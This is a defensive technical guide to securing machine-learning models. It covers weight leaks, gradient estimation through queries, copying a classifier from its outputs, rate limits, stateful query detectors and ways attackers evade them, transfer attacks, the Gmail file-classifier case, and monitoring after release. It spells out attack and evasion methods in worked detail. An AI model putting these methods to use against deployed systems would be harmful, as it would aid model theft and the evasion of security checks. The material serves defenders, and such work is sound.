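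In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first released in May 2026, begins to define the requirements data centres must meet to reach that level. NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on securing AI data centres, which covers access and storage, and took comments until 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* predicts that the final version will influence government contracts.

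AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024, RAND counts at least one and arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Nobody can reverse such a leak, because anyone who downloaded the weights can keep computing exact gradients.

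A permission that is too broad can undo limits elsewhere. RAND describes how Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including passwords, keys and backups of employees' workstations. An access token, a string that grants permission to whoever holds it, covered far more data than its creators intended.

An attacker needs the architecture to use stolen weights, but the architecture is harder to protect than the weights because more people have to know it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some technical knowledge can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. An attacker may also be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A company should therefore assume that anyone who steals its weights can use them.

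### How many queries a gradient takes

In the earlier example of an estimated gradient, the attacker moved each feature in one direction only. Central differences, the textbook method, moves it both up and down by a small amount h and compares the scores:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here f is the model's score, and eᵢ is a change to value i alone. Measuring in both directions cancels most of the error from the curvature of f but takes two queries per value. One gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, takes 301,056 queries, and an iterated attack needs a new gradient at every step.

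Attackers can use far fewer queries because they need only a direction in which the score falls, not the whole gradient. They can, for example, change whole blocks of pixels together. With blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the image has 588 adjustable values instead of 150,528, and estimating a coarse gradient takes 1,176 queries.

Another shortcut is to change every value at once, in random directions:

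ĝ = (1/k) Σⱼ [ ( f(x + h·uⱼ) − f(x − h·uⱼ) ) / 2h ] · uⱼ

Each uⱼ is a random list of +1s and −1s, and k is the number of lists. The more a direction changes the score, the more it counts in the average. With k = 50, an estimate takes 100 queries. On the image, the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.02, but that is about seven times the typical alignment of a single random direction, and the effects of many small steps along such estimates accumulate.

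A budget of 1,000 queries is enough for ten such estimates. NIST says attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per adversarial example, but it cites one paper for this, so the figure shows what a good method can achieve and may not be typical of attacks on every model.

On the 100-feature classifier, an attacker who sees the exact score needs 52 queries before submitting the altered input. The first gives the starting score, and each of the other 51 changes one feature by 0.1 to find the sign of its weight. Moving all 51 features in the directions that reduce the score then lowers it from 0.5 to −0.01.

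### Copying the classifier with 101 queries

If the classifier reports exact probabilities, an attacker can copy it completely. Reversing the formula that turns a score into a probability p gives

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b

The attacker chooses the features x and sees p, so only the 100 weights and the constant b are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation in these 101 unknowns. If no equation follows from the others, 101 queries determine all the unknowns.

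Suppose b is 0.2. The model then returns a probability of 0.5498 for an input of all zeros, and the formula gives b = 0.2. When the first feature is set to 1, the model returns 0.5744, so w₁ + b = 0.3 and w₁ = 0.1. Repeating this for the other 99 features gives the whole model.

Encrypting the weights file does not stop an attacker from copying the model through queries. Once they have the copy, they can compute exact gradients for any input without querying the original again. Estimating the gradient signs without a copy takes 52 queries per input, so copying the model takes fewer queries overall if the attacker wants to alter two or more inputs.

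### What restrictions on output add to the cost

Operators can round the probability or withhold it. The table shows the effect on the 100-feature classifier.

| What users see | Queries before submitting one altered input | Queries to copy the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 52 | 101 |
| Probability to two decimal places | 52, with larger test changes | 101, with errors in the weights |
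| Label only | About 61 | About 1,100 |

Rounding hides the effect of small changes to the input, so the attacker makes bigger ones. Moving a feature by 1 instead of 0.1 shifts the probability by about 0.02, which is visible at two decimal places. In the copying attack, the two answers above round to 0.55 and 0.57, and the attacker calculates a weight of 0.08 instead of 0.1. The estimate still has the right sign, which is usually enough for an attack.

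If users see only labels, the attacker first has to find the boundary between the two labels. Suppose the attacker has a second input with a score of −0.5. The attacker can query the midpoint between the two inputs, keep the half where the label changes, and repeat. After ten queries, this reaches a point with a score between 0 and 0.001. Raising a feature by 0.1 from that point flips the label if the feature's weight is negative and leaves it unchanged if the weight is positive. Testing 51 features this way takes another 51 queries and reveals the signs of their weights.

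To copy the model, the attacker also has to measure how far each feature can move before the label flips. The larger a feature's weight, the smaller the change needed. At about 11 queries per feature, this gives all the weights up to a common factor, which doesn't affect the labels. Withholding probabilities means that copying takes about eleven times as many queries, but it adds fewer than ten queries to the attack on a single input. Label-only attacks on a deep network take more work than in this example because the network's boundary is curved.

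Some services also explain their answers, and an explanation can help an attacker much more than a probability does. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) lists gradient-based explanations among the outputs that model thieves can use. Grad-CAM, for example, uses gradients at one of the network's layers to highlight the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction. If the 100-feature classifier explained its answers by reporting the gradient of its score, a single query would reveal every weight.

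Operators can also add random noise to the reported score. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, moving a feature up and down by 0.1 gives the gradient's sign correctly only 61% of the time. To reach 95%, the attacker has to average about 34 repetitions of the pair of queries. Moving the feature by 1 in each direction gives the correct sign 99.8% of the time with a single pair. On a deep network, such a large move may not reliably show the gradient at the starting point, so noise hinders the attacker more.

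If the noise leaves the label unchanged, the attacker can ignore the score and use the label-only method. Adding the noise before the model chooses a label prevents this but causes errors for honest users. An ordinary input with a score of 0.05 would get the wrong label 16% of the time.

### Sign-in and rate limits

Requiring users to sign in lets an operator count each account's queries and limit them. How much this slows an attack depends on how many queries the attack needs.

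| Limit per account | One gradient by central differences (301,056 queries) | An attack with 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 8.4 hours | 100 seconds |
| 1 a second | 3.5 days | 17 minutes |
| 100 a day | 8.2 years | 10 days |

A limit of one query a second would inconvenience few people who use a service by hand, but it barely delays an efficient attack. A limit of 100 a day delays it much more, although an attacker with ten accounts can still finish in a day. Checking identity or requiring a payment card makes extra accounts harder to get, but these checks also turn away some honest customers and oblige the operator to protect the personal details it collects.

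RAND includes per-account query limits in SL3, mainly to prevent people from stealing a model through its answers. Its experts disagreed about a related measure, limiting the rate of output from any system with access to the weights. Some called it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

### How far copying gets on large models

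Solving for the weights of a large language model is much harder than solving 101 equations, because the model has billions of weights and its equations aren't linear. A token chosen from 50,000 possibilities carries at most about 16 bits of information, and 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each take up 28 billion bits. At 100 tokens a second, an attacker would need at least 200 days to receive that much information. A practical method would take longer, because successive answers repeat much of the same information. RAND likewise estimates that stealing a large model's weights would probably take months under a limit of 100 tokens a second.

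Attackers can recover parts of such a model much sooner. RAND cites 2024 research in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. These matrices connect tokens to the lists of numbers a model uses internally.

Suppose a service reports a score for every token, and the model's last layer computes these 50,000 scores by multiplying a list of 1,000 internal numbers by a matrix. Each list of scores is a linear combination of the matrix's 1,000 columns, so after about 1,000 varied queries, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can then work out how long the internal list is and recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

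That matrix has 50 million entries, less than 1% of a model with 7 billion weights. It doesn't give the attacker the gradient with respect to the input, which also depends on all the earlier layers. The experts RAND interviewed described extracting a complete model this way as anything from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

Most thieves don't need the exact weights, because they can train a surrogate on the target model's answers. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. Some of the attacks need only the labels the target returns, and some use photographs unrelated to the target's task or no real photographs.

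The quality of the copies is hard to judge in general. Researchers measure a copy's accuracy on the original task, its agreement with the target, or the share of its adversarial examples that also fool the target, and a copy can do well on one measure and badly on another. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared with one another, because many papers assume different attackers and report too few of these measures.

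### Detecting a sequence of queries

An operator can also look for the pattern that gradient estimation leaves. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed comparing each query with earlier ones, because attackers tend to send long runs of nearly identical inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design:

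1. The system reduces each query to a short list of features or a fingerprint.
2. It compares the result with those of earlier queries.
3. If any match is closer than a set threshold, it rejects the query or bans the account.

If the 100-feature classifier's features range from 0 to 1, two unrelated inputs with random features are typically about 4 apart in L2 distance. Queries that each change one feature of the same input by 0.1 are at most 0.2 apart. An alarm for any query within 0.8 of an earlier one would catch such queries immediately and rarely go off for unrelated inputs.

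In early work on images, Chen and colleagues found the leading attacks of the time easy to detect, but their system needed a specially trained network to measure how similar queries were. It also cleared its memory after each detection to save computation. *Blacklight* (2020), by Li and colleagues, reports that the system therefore caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries. If a detector needs 50 similar queries to raise an alarm and then deletes them, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries loses about 20 accounts but can still finish the attack.

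Blacklight instead compares fingerprints called hashes, which makes searching a long history faster. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses*, Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to 0% in the best reported case, but those attacks were not designed to evade it.

Attackers can adapt by spacing their queries further apart. On the small classifier, they can change all 100 features by 0.1 in random directions. These queries are 1.0 from the original and about 1.4 from one another, so they don't trigger the alarm at 0.8. With about 70 of them, an attacker can learn roughly 80 of the 100 signs, enough to flip the label. Evading the detector takes fewer than 20 extra queries. An attacker needs more against a deep network, because larger changes give a poorer estimate of the gradient.

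Chen and colleagues anticipated such attacks and introduced query blinding, in which the attacker disguises related queries so they no longer look alike but still give useful answers. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that newer attacks tune the direction and size of each change to stay outside the detector's threshold. It recommends analysing how queries relate across a whole sequence instead of comparing them in pairs.

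*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes attacks that evade Blacklight by changing an image's frequencies, which are its coarse and fine patterns. Its proposed detector also examines the model's answers. An attacker's scores may drift steadily over successive queries, for example from 0.62 to 0.60 to 0.57, while an ordinary user's scores vary irregularly. The researchers tested this detector against attacks designed to evade it, but a patient attacker could try to hide the drift by mixing in unrelated queries.

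None of these detectors would flag the attack that copies the 100-feature classifier from 101 unrelated inputs. Detection can work against thieves who build each query by slightly altering the last one, as some methods for training a copy do, but it is much weaker against those who use ordinary photographs.

### Many accounts and honest users

If a detector keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker can evade it by spreading 1,000 queries over 500 accounts and sending only two from each. Comparing queries across all accounts prevents this, and RAND recommends looking for anomalies both in each user's activity and across all users. However, the operator then has to keep data about everyone's inputs, and some honest customers will set off alarms because they use the same template or upload versions of the same document.

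Ignoring exact duplicates removes many of these false alarms. An attacker normally learns nothing new by repeating a query, since the model gives the same answer. But if the operator adds fresh noise to every answer, the attacker can repeat a query and average out the noise. An operator who both ignores duplicates and adds noise should therefore use the same noise whenever the same input arrives.

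Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag many customers who upload often. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of honest uploads, independently of one another. A customer who uploads 1,000 files has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so banning accounts after a single alarm would drive away the busiest customers. If a ban takes five alarms, the chance falls to 0.4%, while an attacker whose queries nearly all match one another would still reach five quickly. Some customers face a higher risk than this, because saving a document every few minutes produces a long run of similar files.

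The file-sharing company from the earlier examples can limit these drawbacks by restricting only programs and documents with macros, which together make up 2% of its uploads. It already tells customers only whether it has accepted a file. If it also limits each account to 20 programs and macro documents a day, an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes one account 50 days, or 50 accounts one day. Customers can still upload as many photographs as they like. Software developers who need to upload hundreds of programs a day could apply for a higher limit once the company has verified their identity.

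## Does secrecy stop attacks computed on another model?

An attacker with a surrogate model can prepare an adversarial example on their own computer, without the target's weights, and send it to the target in a single query. Query limits therefore don't stop the attack. Developers can try to make such attacks harder by keeping details of the model secret, so that nobody else can build a close copy.

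### Why an attack carries over

Suppose the target's score is linear with weights wᵢ, and the attacker has a surrogate with weights vᵢ. If the attacker moves every feature by ε against the sign of the surrogate's weight, the target's score falls by

ε · Σᵢ wᵢ · sign(vᵢ)

The attack's change to a feature lowers the score if the two models' gradients have the same sign for that feature, and raises it if the signs differ. On the 100-feature classifier, changing each feature by 0.1 flips the label if the signs match for more than 75 features.

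The signs tend to agree because both models learned the same task. Suppose each surrogate weight equals the target's weight plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 84 signs then agree, and the score falls from 0.5 to −0.18. If the errors are twice as large, about 69 agree, the score falls only to 0.12, and the attack fails.

The attacker can then make a larger change. Moving each feature by 0.14 is just enough to flip the label. Or they can train four surrogates and average their gradients, which halves the random error and brings the number of agreeing signs back to about 84. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all four surrogates share, such as those caused by training data that lack a pattern the target relies on.

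Deep networks are more complicated because the gradient changes with the input. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several proposed explanations for transfer. Attacks transfer better when the two models' gradients point in similar directions and when the loss changes smoothly, so that a gradient stays useful some distance from where the attacker computed it. Different models may also rely on the same weak, easily altered signals in the data. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same attack.

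Models that give the same answer can rely on different features of the input. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) describes two networks that both recognised a snake in a photograph, one relying on its belly and the other on its head and tail. An attack that alters mainly the belly might therefore fool only the first network.

### Relatives and robust surrogates

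A surrogate that shares a parent model with the target is especially useful to an attacker, because fine-tuning often changes the parent's weights only slightly. If fine-tuning reversed 5 of the 100 signs in the small classifier, an attack computed on the parent would lower the score by 0.9, compared with 1.0 for an attack computed on the target.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that attacks transfer well between smaller and larger versions of the same network design. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can't count on having another version of it. The study recommends that such an attacker use an adversarially trained surrogate, because attacks computed on one work against a wider range of models. A developer who publishes a robust model may therefore also be giving attackers a good surrogate.

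Adversarially trained targets are harder to attack this way, but only with some surrogates. *RobustBlack* cites a finding that attacks computed on ordinary networks don't transfer to adversarially trained ones, but *Defense That Attacks* reports that attacks transfer well between adversarially trained models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests looking for a surrogate that is sensitive to a compact set of pixels, because other models in the same family of defences tend to be sensitive to the same regions. A tester who uses only ordinary surrogates could therefore badly overestimate a hardened model's resistance.

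### The DUMB study

Researchers often give the attacker and the target the same training data, which makes attacks seem to transfer more easily than they do. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) measured how well attacks transfer when the two sides differ in dataset sources, model architecture and balance, the three factors that DUMB stands for.

The researchers trained models to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of 10,000 images through Bing and another through Google. They trained three architectures on each set at four class balances, from an even split to 20/80, which gave 24 models per task and 72 in all. Each model served as a surrogate against all 24 models for its task. The researchers used seven computed attacks, six of them gradient-based, and six simple image edits, for a total of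 12,960 tests.

| What differed | Values tested | Effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG11 | The largest loss; many attacks almost always failed |
| Class balance | 50/50, 40/60, 30/70, 20/80 | Depended on which class the attacker started from |
| Source of training images | Bing, Google | Smaller, and different from task to task |

When a target model was trained on data split 20/80 between two classes, attackers could easily make an image from the rarer class pass as the more common one, regardless of the class balance in the surrogate's training data. The reverse was extremely difficult. Malware detectors are often trained on far more harmless files than malicious ones, and this imbalance helps attackers, who want malicious files to pass as harmless.

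Attacks also transferred best on the hardest task, distinguishing men from women, where the models had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.95. On that task, the attack designed for transfer succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and differing conditions. Attacks transferred poorly between the models for bicycles and motorbikes, whose F1 scores were at least 0.96.

Simple edits, such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square, don't need a surrogate. They beat the computed attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, and mostly when the surrogate had the wrong architecture. An attacker who knows little about the target may do as well with a simple edit as with a computed attack.

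Alecci and colleagues don't settle whether simple surrogates are better. They cite Demontis and colleagues, who found that simple models have more stable gradients and so make stronger surrogates, and Mao and colleagues, who found no such rule. Their own discussion of the best architecture is inconsistent, and they conclude that none was superior. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that the surrogates with the strongest preference for simple patterns gave the most effective attacks. That preference is different from having few weights, which may explain some of the disagreement.

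Two features of the DUMB study limit what a developer can conclude from it. The researchers allowed much larger changes than most tests do, up to 0.3 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. When all three conditions matched, the surrogate and the target were the same model, so the study never tested a separately trained surrogate that matched the target on all three.

Architecture mattered much less in a later study of deepfake detectors. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, limited changes to 9/255 and found that projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% of the time on the model used to compute the attack and 89.8% on other architectures. All five detectors had been trained on the same images, and deepfake detection depends on subtle traces that small changes easily disturb. A developer can't assume that an unusual architecture will protect a deepfake detector.

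Adversarial training that included examples computed on several architectures cut that 89.8% to 14.4%. But on a second image collection, training against the fast gradient sign method raised that attack's success rate across architectures from 49.2% to 66.0%.

### What should a developer publish?

NCSC advises developers to review information before releasing it, including marketing material, privacy policies, research papers and open-source code. Reviewers with technical and non-technical backgrounds should compare it with known attacks and the system's weaknesses, then decide whether the benefit of publishing justifies the risk. They should also consider future uses of the model, since a research prototype described in detail may later become part of a product.

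NCSC doesn't recommend keeping everything secret. It says sharing designs and findings can help everyone who uses machine learning, and disclosing attacks responsibly is likely to improve security across the industry. It also points out that details of many deployed models may already be public, because much of the field grew out of academic research.

Security engineers have a more basic objection to relying on secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is easy to choose at random and to replace after a leak. A model's architecture is a much worse secret, because developers choose from a few popular designs and changing the architecture means training a new model.

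Openness also lets outsiders look for faults. If a developer hides a model, attackers may still find its weaknesses, while researchers have less chance to find and report them. But publishing the weights lets anyone compute the exact gradient, including people who won't report what they find. Kerckhoffs's argument supports publishing the design and keeping a small secret, not publishing everything.

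### The file classifier in Gmail

Google published Magika, a classifier that identifies a file's type, and also used it in Gmail. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Gmail first checks attachments for known malware, then uses Magika and other tools to send each file to a suitable scanner. If an attacker makes a malicious PDF look like another type of file, Gmail may send it to a scanner that can't recognise the threat.

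At the time, the model in Gmail had the same weights as the published one, so the researchers could compute its exact gradient. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack works like the token swaps described earlier, with bytes in place of tokens.

When the researchers ignored whether the files still worked, changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the test files. They then changed only bytes that could be altered safely, such as those in comments, in seven common formats including PDF and Word. Reaching the same 90% success rate took 13 bytes, or 0.8% of what Magika reads.

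These figures measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, and misidentifying a file is only one step in getting malware delivered. The researchers describe a single demonstration against the whole system, in which they sent a malicious PDF to a Gmail account they controlled. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners missed, and they also had to remove its ".pdf" extension, because Gmail uses extensions to choose a scanner. The demonstration shows that such an attack was possible, but it does not give a success rate for Gmail as a whole.

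The researchers then tested what would happen if Gmail used a different, private model. They assumed the attacker knew the architecture and training method and had similar data, but did not have the private weights or any secret settings.

| What the attacker lacked | Surrogates | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None needed | 90% with 5 bytes changed |
| The weights | 1 | 35% with 10 bytes changed |
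| The weights and the exact positions of the bytes the model reads | Up to 4,096 | Over 90% |
| The weights and a secret key | 512 | 20% with 50 bytes changed |

The paper compares the 35% in the second row with 90% for the exact gradient, but that 90% took only five bytes. With ten bytes, the exact gradient fooled Magika on nearly every file, so retraining the model helped more than the paper's comparison suggests. The benefit of retraining shrank as the attacker trained more surrogates, and with enough of them the attack became almost as effective as one computed on the target itself.

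Hiding which bytes the model reads had the same weakness. An attacker could train surrogates for many possible byte positions, or first narrow them down by sending test files. The researchers also tried similarity unpairing, which trains the public model so that its gradients point in different directions from those of the private model. This defense worked against an attacker who used only the public model, but not against one who trained more surrogates in the same way.

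### A secret key in front of the model

The defence Google deployed uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Before passing a file to the private model, the system applies this round to each block of 16 bytes, using a secret key. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. If an attacker trains a surrogate with a different key, it learns different patterns, so its gradient is a poor guide to the target's.

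The scrambling has to do more than rearrange the inputs. If someone secretly shuffled the inputs of the 100-feature classifier before training, each feature's weight would move with it to the new position. The gradient with respect to the original input would stay the same, so a surrogate trained without the shuffle would work just as well. An AES round also replaces byte values nonlinearly, which a model can't undo as easily.

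More rounds would hide the patterns better, but they greatly reduced accuracy. One round kept the model useful and added less than a microsecond per file. By comparison, adversarial training against changes of up to 15 bytes cut accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to below 90%.

Under this defence, an attacker with 512 surrogates succeeded 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also made the defended model fail. The paper's conclusion also claims a 75% increase in robustness but doesn't state which two measurements it compares, so the 20% figure is more useful.

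Fifty bytes is a small obstacle for a real attacker. The researchers say that most common binary formats have room near the start of a file for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes that a recipient wouldn't notice. They also acknowledge that an attacker who obtains the key and weights, or who can send the target enough queries, could still succeed.

The case provides some support for openness. Magika's developers had warned that it wasn't designed to resist attacks and had invited people to send them adversarial examples, and the study led to a better defence. However, most of the researchers worked at Google and Magika's developers gave them test data, so the case is weaker evidence that independent outsiders would have found the problem and got it fixed.

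### How much protection does secrecy buy?

A lower success rate helps the defender less if the attacker can try again with other files. Some of these will fail for the same reason as the first, but the attacker can send test files to their own Gmail account, as the researchers did, and use only the ones that arrive.

Secrecy also slows the attacker. If a surrogate takes an hour to train, training 4,096 of them takes about 171 days on one machine, or less than two days on 100 machines. That might deter someone sending ordinary spam, but probably not a well-funded group trying to get into a particular company.

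How much secrecy helps a developer depends mainly on how easily others can obtain a good surrogate. If the model is a lightly fine-tuned version of a popular open model, hiding the parent's name achieves little. With only five plausible parents, for example, an attacker can look for one change to an input that fools all five. A model trained from scratch on private data is harder to imitate, unless the attacker can train a copy on its answers.

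The file-sharing company from the earlier examples could train separate models for its servers and its desktop program, so that extracting one wouldn't expose the other. It could also put a keyed scrambling step in front of the server model, if tests showed that the model remained accurate. Replacing a leaked key would mean retraining the model, so the company should work out in advance how long that would take. It should also test the server model against attackers who have the key, to learn how much protection would remain after a leak.

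## What has to continue after release?

A robustness test measures one set of weights against the attacks known at the time. After release, the developer may retrain the model, fine-tune it for a new customer or compress it to fit on a phone. Users may start sending inputs unlike those in the test set. Researchers also publish better attacks, which can lower a model's measured robustness even if the model stays the same, as happened with thermometer encoding.

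A certificate stays valid as attacks improve, but not once the model's weights change. Compression, for example, often changes the weights by storing them less precisely. Suppose it changed every weight of the 100-feature classifier from ±0.1 to ±0.11 and left the example's score at 0.5. The classifier would then withstand changes of up to about 0.045 per feature instead of 0.05.

### Changes that call for a new test

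ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing its security again, but does not define "major". NCSC warns that even routine retraining may produce a model that behaves quite differently, especially on inputs that the old one could only just handle. It accepts lighter testing for an update that affects a single device.

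A team can decide in advance which events require a new test.

| Event | Why the old result may not hold | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, fine-tuning or compression | The weights and gradients are different | Fresh attacks on the new weights |
| New preprocessing or decision threshold | Different changes now flip the label | Fresh attacks on the whole system |
| Drift in the inputs | The test set no longer resembles real use | The same attacks on recent inputs |
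| A better published attack | The earlier attacks may have been too weak | The new attack on the current model |
| Leaked weights or more detailed outputs | Attackers have access that the threat model ruled out | Attacks that use the new access |

A team that retrains every day can't run a full evaluation each time. It could run a short automated attack on every new version, and the full set of attacks once a month or whenever the short one shows a drop in robustness.

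### Comparing two versions

A new model can be more robust on average than the old one and still be vulnerable on inputs where the old one was robust. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call these cases robustness negative flips. They ran a new attack against each of seven robust image classifiers from RobustBench, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Even when one model replaced another that was less robust on average, the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one on about 2–6% of the images.

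In one of these updates, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of images:

| | New model resists | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model resists | 1,043 | 126 |
| Old model fails | 144 | 687 |

The net gain is only 18 images, with a margin of error of about 32 either way, so the new model may not be more robust. The attack also succeeds on 126 images where it failed against the old model. Randomness in the attack could explain some of these flips. A team can estimate how many by attacking the old model twice and comparing the two runs.

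Ordinary accuracy can rise while robustness falls, so a team that tracks only accuracy could release a more vulnerable model. In another update, the researchers fine-tuned the replacement on unaltered images, using a method meant to preserve the old model's correct answers. Accuracy rose from the old model's 84.5% to 94.7%, but robust accuracy fell from 56% to 16%.

Angioni and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training that also penalises the new model when its outputs differ from the old model's on adversarial examples that the old model classified correctly. Over ten updates, it reduced the share of images that flipped from correct to incorrect by an average of 0.18 percentage points, or about four images in 2,000, compared with simply replacing the model. Since this training removes so few flips, a team should count them and look at which inputs they affect. For example, a malware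 scanner's developer might refuse to release a version that is less robust on any file type that has already caused an infection.

### Errors the model cannot report

Once the model is in use, its operator needs some way to learn the right answers, because a model can be highly confident even when it has been fooled. Reviewers can check a random sample of predictions. If they check 200 a day and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, they would expect eight errors a day instead of four. An increase of that size on a single day could easily be chance, but an increase from 28 to 56 over a week is very unlikely to be.

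A sample like this detects drift but not rare attacks. The file-sharing company from the earlier examples receives a million uploads a day, of which 100 are attacks. Reviewers who check 200 uploads a day would see one attack about every 50 days. The company would learn more by scanning last month's uploads again with this month's malware signatures, because security companies may have identified some of the files since then. It should also make it easy for customers to report a file that infected them.

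The operator can also monitor the inputs. If a new file format goes from 1% to 10% of uploads, the last robustness test provides little evidence of how well the model resists attacks on a growing share of the traffic, even if the error rate hasn't changed yet.

There is no agreed way to monitor AI systems after release. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on the subject, mainly about generative systems. Participants said they lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. They also described the lack of a plan for responding when monitoring finds an anomaly. An operator therefore has to set its own alarm levels and decide beforehand who responds to an alarm and what they may switch off.

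### Retraining as a moving target

Regular retraining keeps a model current and may also make an attacker's gradients outdated. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested this on intrusion detectors in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a draft circulated for comment.

One study used a public dataset of network traffic from 2018, divided by day, and built three detectors: a network with two hidden layers, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. It retrained the detectors daily on a random sample of all the traffic so far, so that they would not forget earlier attacks. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples.

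The simulated attacker had full access to each detector on the first day and could alter its input features directly. elShehaby and Matrawy then used the first day's gradients against that day's detector and against the versions retrained one and two days later. These are the accuracies under projected gradient descent:

| Detector | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
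| Two hidden layers | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The two other attacks tested, the fast gradient sign method and another iterated method, followed much the same pattern. But accuracy understates what an attacker still gains. The detector with two hidden layers missed almost no malicious traffic without an attack, but under attack it missed half on the first day, 10% on the second and 14% on the third.

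The linear detector's full recovery is surprising. elShehaby and Matrawy say the detectors recover because retraining shifts the weights, so that changes computed against the old weights no longer line up with the new ones. But a linear model retrained on overlapping data would normally keep most of its weights' signs, and an attack on the 100-feature classifier still works if 84 of 100 signs match. Before relying on this result, a developer should repeat the experiment on other data and for longer than three days.

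The experiment also tests only an attacker who keeps using old gradients. A fresh attack on the retrained detectors, which the published results don't include, might have done as much damage as the attack on the first day. A team that tested each new version only by replaying saved adversarial examples would have recorded at least 92.9% accuracy here, without learning how well the new version resists an attack made for it.

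Retraining helps most if the attacker can't get the new weights and needs more than a day to prepare. If a company sends a new model to its customers' computers every night, the attacker can get the new weights too. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, such as random padding in network packets, because these don't depend on gradients.

### Learning from live inputs

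According to NCSC, a model that learns from its users is a moving target for attackers but also gives them a new way to change it. NCSC cites Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that malicious users influenced through their conversations with it. Gradient matching makes the problem harder because the poisoned examples can have correct labels.

NCSC recommends filtering new data at several points and deploying a retrained model only if it meets set performance targets. The operator can first run the new model alongside the current one or release it to a small group. A human should review the model if it differs greatly from an earlier version. ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning.

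Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow attack. Suppose the alarm goes off when the detection rate for some type of malware falls by more than one percentage point between consecutive versions. An attacker who lowers the rate by half a point a day never sets off the alarm, and after 20 days the rate is ten points lower. Also comparing each version with a fixed, trusted one would raise the alarm on the third day.

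A developer may be able to keep the weights changing without learning from fresh inputs. It could retrain on trusted data from a new random starting point, or hold uploads for two weeks before using them, when their labels are more reliable. Holding uploads back, however, delays the model's learning about new malware. In the Gmail study, an attacker who had to use a separately trained surrogate did much worse than one with the exact weights. elShehaby and Matrawy changed the data and the weights together, so their results don't show how much protection retraining on old data alone would give.

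### Rollback and incident response

If poisoned data has damaged a model, the operator can go back to an earlier version. ETSI recommends being able to restore a "known good state". This requires the weights and the preprocessing code, decision threshold and training data that match them. Poisoning may have started several versions ago, so the operator needs to keep more than the last version.

Rolling back to an older version of the model is the wrong response to an attacker who already has gradients for that version. In the intrusion-detector experiment, restoring the convolutional detector's first-day weights would have cut its accuracy against the old attack from 97.1% to 58.4%. Here the operator needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the model. The file-sharing company could hold all programs for inspection in an isolated environment for a few days, or temporarily refuse documents with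 macros.

ETSI requires developers and operators to write, test and maintain incident response and recovery plans, and to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. For a suspected gradient-based attack, investigators need the exact input, the model version, its output, the account and the time. With these they can rerun the input, search the logs for similar inputs and test whether small random changes restore the correct label. They can't do any of this if the log contains only the label and the time.

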